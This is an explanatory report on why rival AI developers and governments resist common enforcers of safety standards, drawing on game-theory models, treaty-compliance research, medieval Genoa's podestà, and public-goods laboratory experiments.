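# Why rival AI developers and states resist safety standards that a common authority could enforce

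## What enforcement means and why rivals may refuse it

Safety standards for artificial intelligence are rules about how developers build, test and release AI systems. The disputed ones mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a handful of rival companies build in a handful of countries. Companies and governments often say they want common standards, but they tend to disagree about who may punish a developer that breaks one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a safety framework, which describes how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models. They add that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. Meta and Nvidia have objected to a proposed American standards body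 for frontier AI.

Governments argued over enforceable rules for warships, tariffs, fishing and oil tankers long before AI, and most of the theory comes from those disputes. It starts from the puzzle that rivals who would all do better under an enforced rule may still have good reasons to refuse the enforcer.

### Four jobs and two kinds of enforcer

A safety standard might forbid developers from releasing a model before testing whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Someone has to write that rule, and someone has to verify it, which means checking whether each developer follows it, whether or not the checker can punish violations. The checker might be an auditor, an outside organisation that examines a developer's models or practices and reports what it finds. Someone then has to judge whether a hurried test counts as a breach. Finally, someone has to punish breaches, for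 example with a fine or a ban on sales.

Debates about "oversight" often fail to separate these four jobs, even though a developer may welcome one of them and fight another. Enforcement power is the ability to make a party worse off for breaking a rule. An auditor who can only publish a report has a little of it, since a damaging report harms the party it criticizes. A committee that writes excellent standards may have none. A common authority is one body whose decisions bind several rivals, and it may do all four jobs or only some.

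Enforcers also differ in where their power comes from. A sovereign enforcer is a government that can compel obedience within its territory by law and, if necessary, by force. A non-sovereign enforcer can punish only with powers lent to it by its members, its customers or a government, such as the power to expel members, publicise violations or restrict market access. A self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its own members, usually works this way, with or without government oversight.

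A sovereign state can enforce standards on a company in its territory without the company's consent. The company can obey, lobby, sue or move. An enforcer that isn't sovereign normally needs the consent of the parties it will punish, and they can often withdraw later. The same is true when the parties are states, since no government has authority over them all.

### A race between two developers

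A small game, with payoffs invented for this report, shows why consent is hard to get. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to comply with a safety standard or race ahead without it. Each cell of the table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B complies | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B complies with a safety standard, developer A gets 5 by racing and 3 by complying. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by complying. A does better by racing in both cases, and so does B, so both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had complied. A lone racer is a free rider, a party that gains from others' restraint without restraining itself. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and people often apply it to AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper,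 applies it this way and lists difficulty of enforcement among five conditions that produce the dilemma. But a perfect enforcer would raise each developer's payoff from 1 to 3, so the difficulty of enforcement still needs explaining.

An enforcer adds a penalty F, which a developer that races suffers with probability p. A developer that complies may also suffer it, through error, bias or abuse. This wrongful penalty has probability q.

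When its rival complies, a developer expects 3 − qF from complying and 5 − pF from racing. Complying is at least as good when 3 − qF ≥ 5 − pF, which rearranges to the compliance condition:

(p − q)F ≥ 2

When the rival races, the same comparison only requires (p − q)F ≥ 1, so a penalty that meets the compliance condition makes compliance the better choice whatever the rival does. Deterrence depends on the gap between p and q, because a developer that expects to be punished either way has no reason to comply.

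The developers must also be willing to accept the enforcer in the first place. Without it both race and get 1. With it both comply and expect 3 − qF. They join only if 3 − qF ≥ 1, which gives the joining condition:

qF ≤ 2

The penalty must be large enough to make the parties comply but small enough that they consent to enforcement. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the minimum is 2/0.4 = 5 and the maximum is 2/0.1 = 20, so any penalty from 5 to 20 works. If q rises to 0.3, the minimum rises to 10 and the maximum falls to about 6.7. No penalty works then, because any penalty large enough to deter cheating is too large for the parties to accept. In this game, a workable penalty exists only if p is at least twice q, meaning the enforcer must be at least twice as likely to punish a racer as to punish a complier.

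So far both developers do equally badly without an agreement. If one of them is instead well ahead and expects 2.5 from an open race, that 2.5 is its outside option, meaning what it expects to get if it refuses the common authority. It will then join only if 3 − qF ≥ 2.5, or qF ≤ 0.5. With q = 0.1, the ceiling on F falls from 20 to 5.

| p | q | Outside option | Lowest penalty that secures compliance | Highest penalty the party accepts |
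|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |

Only F = 5 works, with almost no margin. If q turns out to be 0.11, the leader will accept no penalty above about 4.5, but compliance needs at least 5.1. The leader in effect demands an enforcer five times as likely to punish the guilty as the innocent, while the laggard accepts one only twice as likely. They will therefore disagree about how strong the authority should be, even if both sincerely want everyone to comply.

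The worst a non-sovereign enforcer can do may be to expel a member. In the game, an expelled laggard falls back on its outside option and loses 3 − 1 = 2 in a single round. With F = 2, the compliance condition requires p − q = 1, so the enforcer must catch every breach and never make a mistake. Expulsion becomes a serious threat only when the parties expect to deal with each other for a long time. Ignoring any discount on the future, the laggard loses 6 over three rounds, while the leader loses only 0.5 a round, or 5 over ten.

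A sovereign can set F by law, and the joining condition then no longer applies to companies in its territory. But a company that would have refused to join will spend money to stop or weaken the law.

### Six reasons to refuse

If F = 10, p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, each developer expects a payoff of 2 inside the agreement and 1 outside it. Several things could eliminate this margin of 1.

Fear of a wrongful penalty is the most direct reason to refuse. At F = 10, a developer refuses once it estimates q to be above 0.2. Vague standards raise q. An inspector can weigh a ship, but deciding whether a company tested its model "adequately" takes judgement, and honest inspectors will disagree. An appeals process would lower q, but it may also lower p if guilty parties appeal too.

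A regulator is captured when some of those it regulates control it and use it for their own ends. In the game, this means that q differs between the parties. If a captured enforcer never wrongly punishes developer A but punishes a compliant developer B three times in ten, A's expected payoff is 3 and B's is 0, so B does better in the open race. The captor can also leave the penalties alone and shape the standard so that compliance costs its rivals more. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* attributes the largest companies' calls for regulation at least partly to the hope that friendly rules will consolidate their position and raise competitors' costs. A smaller developer that suspects this can favour safety standards and still vote against the body that would enforce them.

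Even a developer that follows the safety standards is certain to expose secrets when it lets inspectors in. If it would lose more advantage this way than it would gain by joining, it refuses, however fair the enforcer. To explain why the Soviet Union regarded inspectors as spies, Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, cites Nikita Khrushchev's remark to the American envoy Averell Harriman that nobody can stop a mouse in a room from going for the cheese.

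The leader's payoff of 2.5 was one example of a good outside option, and governments have one too. According to Just Security, most states worry that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere, and only a few jurisdictions are large enough or single-minded enough to impose tough controls anyway. The worry grows as more states sign up. The joining condition assumed that everybody races if one party refuses. If the rival stays bound instead, a lone refuser gets 5, which is more than any enforcer can offer it. An authority among equals must therefore either wait to start until all the important rivals have joined or make staying outside less attractive.

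A party may refuse enforcement because it doubts that others will be held to the rule, even if it has no complaint about how the enforcer would treat it. Suppose the enforcer catches A's breaches half the time but B's only one time in five, perhaps because B's laboratories are in a country that admits no inspectors. At F = 10, B expects 3 from racing and 2 from complying, so it races. A still faces the full risk of punishment and does best to comply. It then expects −1, compared with 1 outside the agreement, so it has reason to refuse.

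A developer or state may reject an enforcer whose present powers it accepts because it fears those powers will grow. This would matter little if it could always leave, but leaving may become expensive or illegal. Suppose that joining is permanent and that with probability g the enforcer later raises the penalty from 10 to 40. The expected loss from wrongful penalties then rises from 1 to 1 + 3g, and a developer joins only if g is at most one in three.

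These reasons do not all have the same remedy. Better inspection raises p and should lower q, which helps with wrongful penalties and doubts about rivals. But it also exposes more secrets and requires the kind of powers that people expect to grow.

Real decision-makers may not behave like the parties in the game. In *How The Prospect of Non-Compliance Affects Elite Preferences for International Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor (2015) put a version of the joining decision to 95 American policy elites, including former members of Congress and senior trade officials, with an average of 22 years' experience. The survey described a trade agreement and separately varied whether the respondent's own country had a 50% chance of later failing to comply and whether the agreement had formal enforcement. The risk of non-compliance made respondents significantly less willing to join, and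 formal enforcement made no difference to that aversion. Respondents who put more weight on the future were more put off by the risk of breaking a promise.

This supports half of the joining condition, since people do anticipate their own possible failure and hold back. But if they held back because they feared the official penalty, the aversion should have been stronger where the agreement had one. The respondents may have had reputation or informal retaliation in mind, and the experiment cannot separate these. It also concerned a country that actually defaults, and a party that complies but is wrongly punished may feel quite differently. Still, the result is evidence against expecting hesitant parties to sign once an agreement's penalties are removed.

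### Why a deal that will hold is harder to strike

Unlike the two developers, who had only one agreement to accept or refuse, real rivals have to choose among many, and they rank them differently. Fearon argues that this bargaining gets harder when the parties expect the agreement to last.

His model has two stages. Two states first bargain over two possible deals, x and y. Both prefer either deal to none, but state 1 prefers x and state 2 prefers y. Each holds out in the hope that the other will concede, which economists call a war of attrition. Every period without agreement reduces state 1's payoff by c₁ and state 2's by c₂. Once one side concedes, the enforcement stage begins. This is an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with no common authority, so each state punishes any breach it observes by never cooperating again.

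The enforcement stage gives familiar results. A deal is more likely to hold when the states care about the future, detect breaches quickly, gain little from cheating and lose a lot if cooperation collapses. Scholars of cooperation had concluded that a long "shadow of the future", a strong concern for later payoffs, makes cooperation more likely. Fearon finds that it also delays it. If the states do not settle at once, the expected wait is

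(x − y) / ( r [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)] )

where x − y measures how far apart the two deals are and r is the rate at which the states discount the future. As r falls towards zero, the wait grows without limit. A state that cares about the distant future has more to gain from better terms, because it will live under them for longer, and it loses less by waiting another year to get them.

In Fearon's numerical example, x − y is 1, both costs are 5 and leaders discount the future at 10% a year. The expected wait for agreement is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is about 63%. At a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives an expected wait of two years and about a 39% chance of agreement within the first year. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium of the game, which also has quicker ones.

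In a second version of the model, which brings back the outside option, each state knows how much it loses by going without a deal, but not how much the other loses. Losses range from 1 to 2, and the state with the smaller loss holds out longer. At a 10% discount rate, a state with a loss of 1.5 waits about four years before conceding, and one with a loss of 1.1 waits about seventeen. By holding out, a state also proves that it can bear to go without a deal. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, reasoned this way in June 1955. He argued that the Soviet economy could not match American arms production forever, so the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return.

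Fearon also argues that parties who expect a deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain hard over it. They may sign something vague, talk for appearances, or not talk at all. Serious bargaining is therefore a sign that the parties think enforcement is feasible. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated seriously over a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which each could detect from afar and answer with tests of its own. By the same reasoning, many rivals may quickly sign a declaration on AI safety because no one expects it to bind them. A long fight over the seats and voting rules of an enforcement body may be evidence that the parties take the body seriously.

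Fearon acknowledges that his argument depends on bargainers having only two deals to choose from. If they can choose any compromise between the two and know each other's position, the standard models predict immediate agreement whatever the discount rate. If they have private information, theory allows either result. He also grants that leaders' discount rates are very hard to measure, and he presents his cases as a preliminary assessment. The model therefore establishes that an arrangement can be harder to conclude because it is durable and enforceable, but not how often this happens or how much of any particular delay it explains.

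### What high compliance proves

The problem may be smaller than it looks. By most accounts, states keep their treaties most of the time, even though hardly any treaty has a serious penalty attached. Rivals might therefore lose little by agreeing to standards without an enforcer.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that this inference is mistaken, and they illustrate why with a story. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music budgets did any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75% of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the wrong notes, finds equally few in both districts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

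States tend to choose treaties they can keep, so Downs and colleagues measure an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. A shallow agreement needs little enforcement because nobody gains much by breaking it. In their worked example, two states start with tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if the victim of a breach retaliates for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent retaliation supports a cut of no more than 37.19%. That limit depends on the payoffs and discount rate they chose, but deeper agreements would need heavier punishment under other values too.

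They find many shallow treaties. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. The second agreement allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70%. Governments around the Mediterranean agreed on a pollution plan by removing any meaningful limit on dumping, and pollution increased.

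But the strategic arms reduction agreements at the end of the Cold War were deep, cutting the warheads they covered by 40%, and they had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the earlier trajectory is no longer a fair guide to what would have happened without the treaties. This answer is reasonable but also rather convenient, because nobody observes what states would have done without a treaty, and a defender of the theory can reclassify almost any deep, unenforced agreement as shallow by changing the baseline. Downs and colleagues themselves call their measure of depth crude.

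Even if every AI company that published a safety framework kept to it, that would be weak evidence about whether companies need an enforcer. Each company wrote its own framework and may have promised only what it already planned to do, so one would first have to know what each would have done without the framework.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993), the leading statement of the view that Downs and colleagues attack, holds that nobody can verify the general level of compliance, and it proposes only as a working assumption that states tend to comply. It gives three reasons for this assumption. Recalculating costs and benefits takes scarce official time, so governments follow the established rule unless circumstances have clearly changed. An official who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. States also need not sign agreements that do not suit them, and negotiation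 often changes their idea of what does.

Chayes and Chayes believe that most treaty breaches are not calculated cheating. As Downs and colleagues summarise their view, the usual causes are unclear treaty language, limited capacity to carry out the obligation, and social or economic changes beyond a government's control. Chayes and Chayes therefore consider sanctions the wrong tool, as well as costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect. They prefer help with money and expertise, a good procedure for settling disputes, and openness about what each state is doing.

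In the two-developer game, this is a claim about q. If most apparent breaches are honest failures, an enforcer that punishes breaches will mostly punish parties that tried to comply, and the joining condition becomes very hard to meet. The claim therefore gives strong support to a developer that wants to refuse an enforcer.

The record of actual breaches is mixed, but it contains too much deliberate cheating for the claim to hold as a general rule. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20%, and so did an Italian cruiser. The treaty was vague about what counted as a naval base, which explains some of the disputes over Pacific islands but not the oversized cruisers. In the international fisheries commissions, the main violators were often rich countries that could afford to monitor their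 fleets but saw little point in restraining their own fishermen while others ignored the rules. The same doubt about others led developer A to refuse when the enforcer could not reach B.

Oil tankers are the most instructive case, partly because the other side had claimed it as a success. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but actual discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate tanks for ballast water, at considerable expense to tanker owners. A ship without the right certificate could be denied access to a port or detained there at a cost of some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty but accept that openness was also critical. The case cannot really separate the two, because the new rule changed several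 things at once. The chance of detection, p, rose because a missing tank is far easier to detect than oil released at night in mid-ocean. The penalty, F, rose because detention cost much more than the old fines. The chance of a false accusation, q, stayed low because an inspector is unlikely to report a tank missing when it is there, but few standards for AI models are yet as easy to check.

Downs and colleagues say they chose these examples to contradict a generalisation. The examples show that deliberate breach matters where the stakes are high, but they cannot show what share of all breaches is deliberate. Chayes and Chayes may still be right about that. Downs and colleagues also concede that changes in technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have historically produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, but they object that governments know much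 less about how to bring about such changes.

They also suggest a motive that none of the six reasons covers. Political leaders who generally favour free trade know that a domestic industry will one day offer them a great deal for protection. So they agree to penalties heavy enough to stop constant cheating but light enough to let them cheat when an industry offers enough. Leaders with this motive will seldom admit it. Fearon notes that when the American military cited monitoring problems in objecting to the first strategic arms agreement, this was often an acceptable cover for disliking its terms. One partial check is how a party responds to making the enforcer more accurate. A party that fears wrongful penalties should welcome a change that lowers q, such as independent judges or a right of appeal. If it still opposes anything that would raise p, it either has secrets to protect or wants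 to keep the option of racing.

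## Rivals who choose their own enforcer: medieval Genoa and laboratory groups

In the two-developer game, the enforcer's powers are fixed in advance and the rivals can only accept or refuse it, but real rivals sometimes get to design their own. In 1194, after thirty years of intermittent war between its leading clans, the Italian trading city of Genoa handed its government to an outsider called a podestà, who served for a fixed term, usually a year, and then left. The Genoese kept hiring podestàs until 1339. More recently, economists have let volunteers in laboratories choose or build an enforcer, which gives a second kind of evidence about when rivals agree to be punished.

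### Two clans without an enforcer

Genoa's two most important clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, descended from a tenth-century viscount. The city nominally belonged to the Holy Roman Empire, but the emperor could not lend it ships or soldiers, so shortly after 1096 the residents formed a commune, a sworn association led by elected consuls. The consuls could coordinate the clans but not compel them, because the clans had most of the money and fighting men.

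In *Building a State*, the economist Avner Greif argues that the clans' rivalry left Genoa poorer than it could have been, even in years when nobody fought. The clans could make money together by piracy, or by winning trading privileges such as ports and lower customs duties from foreign rulers who wanted Genoa's fleet on their side. Trade offered more in the long run, but every new privilege made the city more valuable to a clan that seized it. Genoa also stopped raiding any ruler who granted a privilege, so the clans had less joint piracy to lose if they fought each other. Each clan therefore had to spend more on its forces to deter the other. In Greif's model, the clans stop acquiring privileges once the extra income no longer covers the extra military spending.

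The neighbouring port of Pisa did not have this problem, because a single clan held 65% of its known leadership posts until 1153. Pisa had at most 60% of Genoa's population, yet by 1154 it had privileges from Byzantium to Spain, while Genoa apparently had none in Byzantium, Egypt, Sicily or North Africa. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two cities may have differed in other ways. Still, Genoa's clans were building fortified enclaves with defensive towers by 1143, during a long peace, which is hard to explain unless they feared each other.

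Genoa's two rival clans cooperated for a while under an outside threat. When the emperor Frederick Barbarossa marched into Italy in 1154, a clan that seized Genoa would have had to face him without its rival's help. The clans shared the consulate for the first time in 49 years and won privileges around the Mediterranean. In 1164 a new civil war in Germany removed the threat. The clans now had a much richer city to fight over, and they went to war that year. They fought until 1169 and again from 1189 to 1194.

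In 1194 another emperor, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. A refusal would have angered him and might have given Pisa the Sicilian trade. The Carmadinos still refused to contribute, left the commune and threatened to found a rival one. Greif thinks they had learned from 1164 not to rely on a foreign threat to keep the peace, and were holding out for a change in how the city was governed. The emperor's agent then proposed an imperial podestà, and the Maneciano-dominated consulate accepted.

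The emperor presumably hoped to control Genoa through this official. But when the first podestà died on the Sicilian campaign, the Genoese appointed his successor without asking the emperor. The emperor threatened to treat them as rebels, but they kept the office and chose its holders themselves.

### The rules of the office

The podestà was the city's military leader, chief judge and administrator. The Genoese revised the terms of his employment over several decades, and most of the terms guarded against something an enforcer might do or become.

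Genoa's enforcer, the podestà, had to come from outside the city. The clans had already tried a local go-between, the della Volta clan, which had married into both sides. It helped to balance them after 1154 but ended up in the Carmadino faction. Pisa created the same office in 1190 but gave it to a local count, who served on the emperor's behalf. By 1199 the Visconti, who had dominated Pisa before, controlled the office. Pisa appointed outsiders only after a war between the Visconti and the count's family in 1237.

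A council with members from different parts of the city chose each podestà, so that no clan could control the choice. The outgoing podestà supervised the selection. At the end of his term, he and his soldiers had to leave and stay away for several years. This left him little time to build a following, and a clan that disliked him never had to wait long for his replacement.

Genoa paid its podestà generously, but only if no clan dominated the city when his term ended, so he would lose his wage if he helped one clan win. He brought his own judges and soldiers, a force that the historian Vito Vitale describes as neither negligible nor considerable.

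The ban on local ties covered the podestà and his relatives to the third degree. They could not marry in Genoa, buy property there, do business or even socialise with the Genoese. Each clan dominated its own part of the city, so the podestà moved from quarter to quarter until the city built him special housing.

After his term, the podestà had to stay another fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and he had to pay a fine for any breach of the rules before he could leave. Many Italian cities hired podestàs, so a good record could win him another post. The Genoese had reason to pay him what they had promised, because they would soon need another good candidate. An official read each contract aloud before the parliament of the podestà's home city, so a default would have been public.

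The Genoese also limited what their enforcer could decide alone. From 1196, eight officials, one from each district, helped run the administration, and very few of them came from the families that had fought the civil wars. Later, a council had to approve the office's regulations, and major decisions went to the assembly of all citizens with full rights. In 1229 the city codified its laws. Most of the earlier rules protected the clans against a rival's control of the enforcer or a seizure of power. The written code should also have reduced wrongful penalties, because it left the judge less to interpret.

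### Strong enough to tip a fight, too weak to rule

A podestà strong enough to subdue either clan by himself might have taken the city. Greif argues that a weaker one could still be effective because, if one clan attacked, he would join the other, and together they would probably win.

But the attacker could promise the podestà a fortune to change sides. Once it rules the city, though, it has no reason to pay him more than it takes to stop him from fighting for control himself. A podestà with a small force would probably lose that fight, so he can expect little or nothing. Because he knows this in advance, his weakness makes him hard to bribe.

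Let W be his wage and c the cost of fighting. Let s be the chance that he and the attacked clan defeat the attacker, t the chance that he could later defeat the attacker alone, and V the value to him of ruling Genoa. The largest bribe he can count on, B, is tV − c, or nothing if that is negative. He defends the attacked clan when

sW − c ≥ B

The attacked clan must also be willing to fight. It has a strong reason to, because the podestà helps only a clan that defends itself. Finally, a clan considering an attack must expect to gain less from war than from peace, and the podestà's soldiers are meant to ensure that it does.

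The balance can be narrow, as in this made-up example. Suppose W is 10, c is 2 and V is 40. A clan gets 45 from continued peace, 100 from ruling alone and nothing if it attacks and loses.

| Podestà's force | Attacker's chance if he defends | His chance alone against the attacker (t) | His payoff from defending | Largest bribe he can count on | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 48% | 1% | 3.2 | 0 | 46 |
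| Moderate | 30% | 10% | 5 | 2 | 28 |
| Large | 15% | 30% | 6.5 | 10 | 90 |

With a tiny force, the podestà is honest but too weak to deter an attack, because a clan expects 46 from war and 45 from peace. With a large force, he does better by taking a bribe of 10 and letting the attacker have the city. Only the moderate force keeps the peace. If the city raised his wage to 15, even a podestà with the large force would defend the attacked clan, since he would expect 10.75 from doing so, which is more than the bribe. A city that pays well can therefore safely employ a stronger enforcer.

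The clans also have to be fairly equal in strength. If one clan had an even chance of beating the other clan and the podestà's moderate force combined, it would expect 48 from war and would attack.

The podestà was a sovereign enforcer in some cases and a non-sovereign one in others. He ruled a territory by law and had soldiers, so an ordinary Genoese would have experienced him as a sovereign. Against a clan, he was a non-sovereign enforcer because he depended on force that the other clan lent him. The clans accepted his power over them partly because he could not use it against one without the other's help.

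### What historians dispute, and why the system ended

Genoa was at peace in 1195 for the first time in many years. From 1191 to 1214 its long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year, compared with 3% from 1160 to 1191. By 1314 trade was more than 46 times its value in 1160. The population more than tripled in the thirteenth century. The city clearly did well under the podestà, but he may deserve less credit for this growth than he seems to. Thirty years of intermittent civil war would have depressed the earlier figures, and the trade estimates depend on the surviving registers of a few notaries.

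Greif reports a long debate among historians about how the podestà kept the peace. Vitale saw him as a professional administrator who also removed the competition for consular posts, and thought the clans stayed peaceful because they gained from cooperating. Others, such as Jacques Heers, credited the podestà's military power. Greif objects that cooperation had also benefited the clans under the consuls, who could not prevent civil war. He adds that a podestà strong enough to impose peace should have been strong enough to make himself dictator, which none ever tried.

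The balance condition answers both objections, and the rules of the office match it well. But the rules would also make sense if the Genoese only wanted an honest administrator. A modern city might ban its officials from local business deals without fearing a coup. A podestà who joined an attacked clan in battle, or who turned down a bribe, would be better evidence, but Greif's account of how the office worked describes neither. If deterrence worked, there would be few such battles to find, so the theory is hard to test on Genoa alone.

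Greif argues that the podestà's success also weakened the conditions it depended on. The system ended the wars between the clans but gave them no reason to disarm. A clan that fell behind was in danger, and one that got ahead might profit from a rival's temporary weakness, so both kept building fortifications and recruiting followers. The podestà, whose wage depended on a balance between the clans, had no reason to break up either of them. As the city grew, control of it became more valuable, but the punishment for a failed rebellion did not increase.

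Trade also enriched families outside the two clans, which formed armed factions of their own. Others joined *alberghi*, in which several families took a common surname and agreed by contract to act as one clan. A small force that can tip a fight between two equal sides is less useful among many unequal ones. In 1311 the city tried submitting to a stronger ruler, the king of Germany. The podestà system broke down in 1339, and Genoa had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next two hundred years.

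Some of the evidence for this decline is weaker than it looks. Greif compares overseas trade contracts from two notaries to show how feuds had damaged public life. Merchants signed 88% of the contracts from 1155–64 in public places such as churches and markets, but signed 90% of those from 1186 in private places. Both sets predate the first podestà, so they are evidence of what civil war had done to Genoa, but not of whether the podestà later failed to repair it. The podestà system also lasted 145 years, longer than most political arrangements, and a theory that predicts eventual collapse without giving a date fits almost any lifespan.

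A different kind of enforcer, the Bank of San Giorgio, later protected property in Genoa. The city could not repay its debts after Venice defeated it in 1381, so it ceded tax revenues to its creditors, who organised themselves as the bank. This let the holders of thousands of separate claims act together, and the bank came to administer most of the towns under Genoese rule. Machiavelli observed that whoever took power in Genoa had to respect the bank's rights, since it had arms, money and influence and would rebel if abused.

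### Moving to the group that punishes

The Carmadinos demanded a new system only after living through the failure of the old one. *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) studied a similar change of mind in a laboratory, where 84 participants, divided into seven sets of 12, played for 30 rounds.

At the start of each round, every player chose to join a group with sanctions or one without. Players then received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among everyone in that group, including those who had put in nothing. In a group of eight, a player got back only 0.2 tokens for each one contributed, so keeping everything was always the selfish choice. Economists call this a public goods game, and it extends the two-developer dilemma to more players.

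All players then received another 20 tokens. Those in the group with sanctions could see what each member had contributed and could spend tokens to punish or reward one another. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, and each token spent on a reward gave the target one. Players saw how both groups had fared before making their next choice.

Many players at first preferred the group without sanctions, which the abstract, quoted in Giberson (2006), calls an "initial aversion" to sanctions. By the last round, 78 of the 84 players (92.86%) had chosen the group with sanctions. The abstract slightly overstates this result when it calls the other group "fully depopulated", since six players still chose it.

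In the last round, members of the sanctioning group contributed an average of 19.29 tokens and earned 51.39, while members of the other group contributed 3.21 and earned 41.93. If all members contribute everything and nobody spends anything on sanctions, each earns 52. The sanctioning group therefore got most of the benefit of penalties while hardly using them.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European countries (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, 2023). In all seven laboratories most players ended up in the group with sanctions, though the share ranged from 64% in Oxford to 97% in Zurich. Five laboratories met every test the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford too few players chose sanctions to meet the test, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the group with sanctions did not earn significantly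 more than the group without them.

Familiarity therefore seems to reduce the fear of sanctions, at least where players can see that sanctions benefit them. But these players could leave after any round, and the size of the penalty could never change, so they had no reason to fear that an enforcer's powers would grow. They also did not hand power to a common authority, since every member of the sanctioning group could punish every other member. An experiment closer to Genoa's situation would have players create one central body and then live under its decisions.

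### Founding a body that others can stay out of

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let players set up their own enforcer. Groups of four played together for 20 rounds. At the start of each round, each player had 20 points and said whether they would join a body that required its members to contribute all their points to a shared pool. The volunteers were told how many of them there were, then voted on whether to form the body. It formed only if they all agreed, and its members split a running cost of 2 points. Non-members could not vote, did not share the cost and could keep their points.

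Each point contributed returned 0.4 points to every player in the group in one version and 0.65 points in another. The table gives the payoffs if outsiders contribute nothing.

| Members | Each member, return 0.4 | Each outsider, return 0.4 | Each member, return 0.65 | Each outsider, return 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 | 25 | 46 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 | 38.3 | 59 |
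| 4 | 31.5 | – | 51.5 | – |

At a return of 0.4, three members do better than they would if nobody contributed, but the player who stays out does best. Players who cared only about points would set up the smallest body that benefits its members, with three members in the first version and two in the second, and let everyone else free-ride.

The players behaved differently. Of the 164 participants, 44 played each of these versions, and the rest played the same public goods games without the chance to found a body. At least one player volunteered in nearly every round, and when that happened, the body formed 43% of the time at a return of 0.4 and 61% of the time at 0.65. All four players were members in 83% of the bodies formed at the lower return and 68% of those formed at the higher one.

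When someone stayed out, the others usually refused to found the body. At a return of 0.4, three volunteers founded it in 23% of the 65 rounds in which they had the chance, while four did so in 69% of 114. At a return of 0.65, the rates were 37% and 91%. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unfair outcomes and note that players refused less often when refusal cost them more.

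The unanimity rule makes this reluctance look stronger than it was, because one objector could stop the rest. If volunteers voted independently, a founding rate of 23% with three volunteers implies that each said yes about 61% of the time, and a rate of 69% with four implies about 91%. Most individuals may therefore have been willing to accept one outsider.

Refusing also lost a player fewer points than the table suggests. In rounds with no body, players in the 0.4 version still contributed 4.2 points on average, which gives each of them about 22.5. A body of three would have given its members 23.3. By giving up less than one point, a player could deny the outsider a free ride and perhaps persuade him to join next time. Because the same four people played together for 20 rounds, refusing out of resentment would look much like refusing as a tactic.

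The tactic, if it was one, worked, as all-member bodies became more common over the rounds. In the last five rounds at a return of 0.4, four volunteers founded the body 94% of the time. Having the option to found a body more than doubled average contributions at that return, from 5.0 to 10.6. At a return of 0.65, contributions rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, which could be chance, and they averaged 8.5 in rounds where the body failed to form. A failed attempt at common enforcement may therefore leave people less cooperative than if they had never had the option, although the evidence was only marginally significant.

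In these versions the body never punished anyone, because its members could not break the rule. Another 52 participants played a version with real penalties. They learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. No version allowed the body to penalise a member who had contributed in full, so the players never faced an enforcer that might treat them unfairly.

### When cooperators are punished

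Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that unfair punishment can be common. They ran the same public goods game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. Students played in groups of four, with ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. Each token a player contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. In the rounds with punishment, a player could spend up to ten tokens punishing each of the others, and each token spent took three from the target. Players did not learn who had punished them.

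Students in every city punished those who contributed less than they did, with fairly small differences between cities. Some students also punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities students punished high contributors as harshly as low ones. The table shows average contributions, out of 20, in nine of the cities, starting with the one where antisocial punishment was lowest.

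| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
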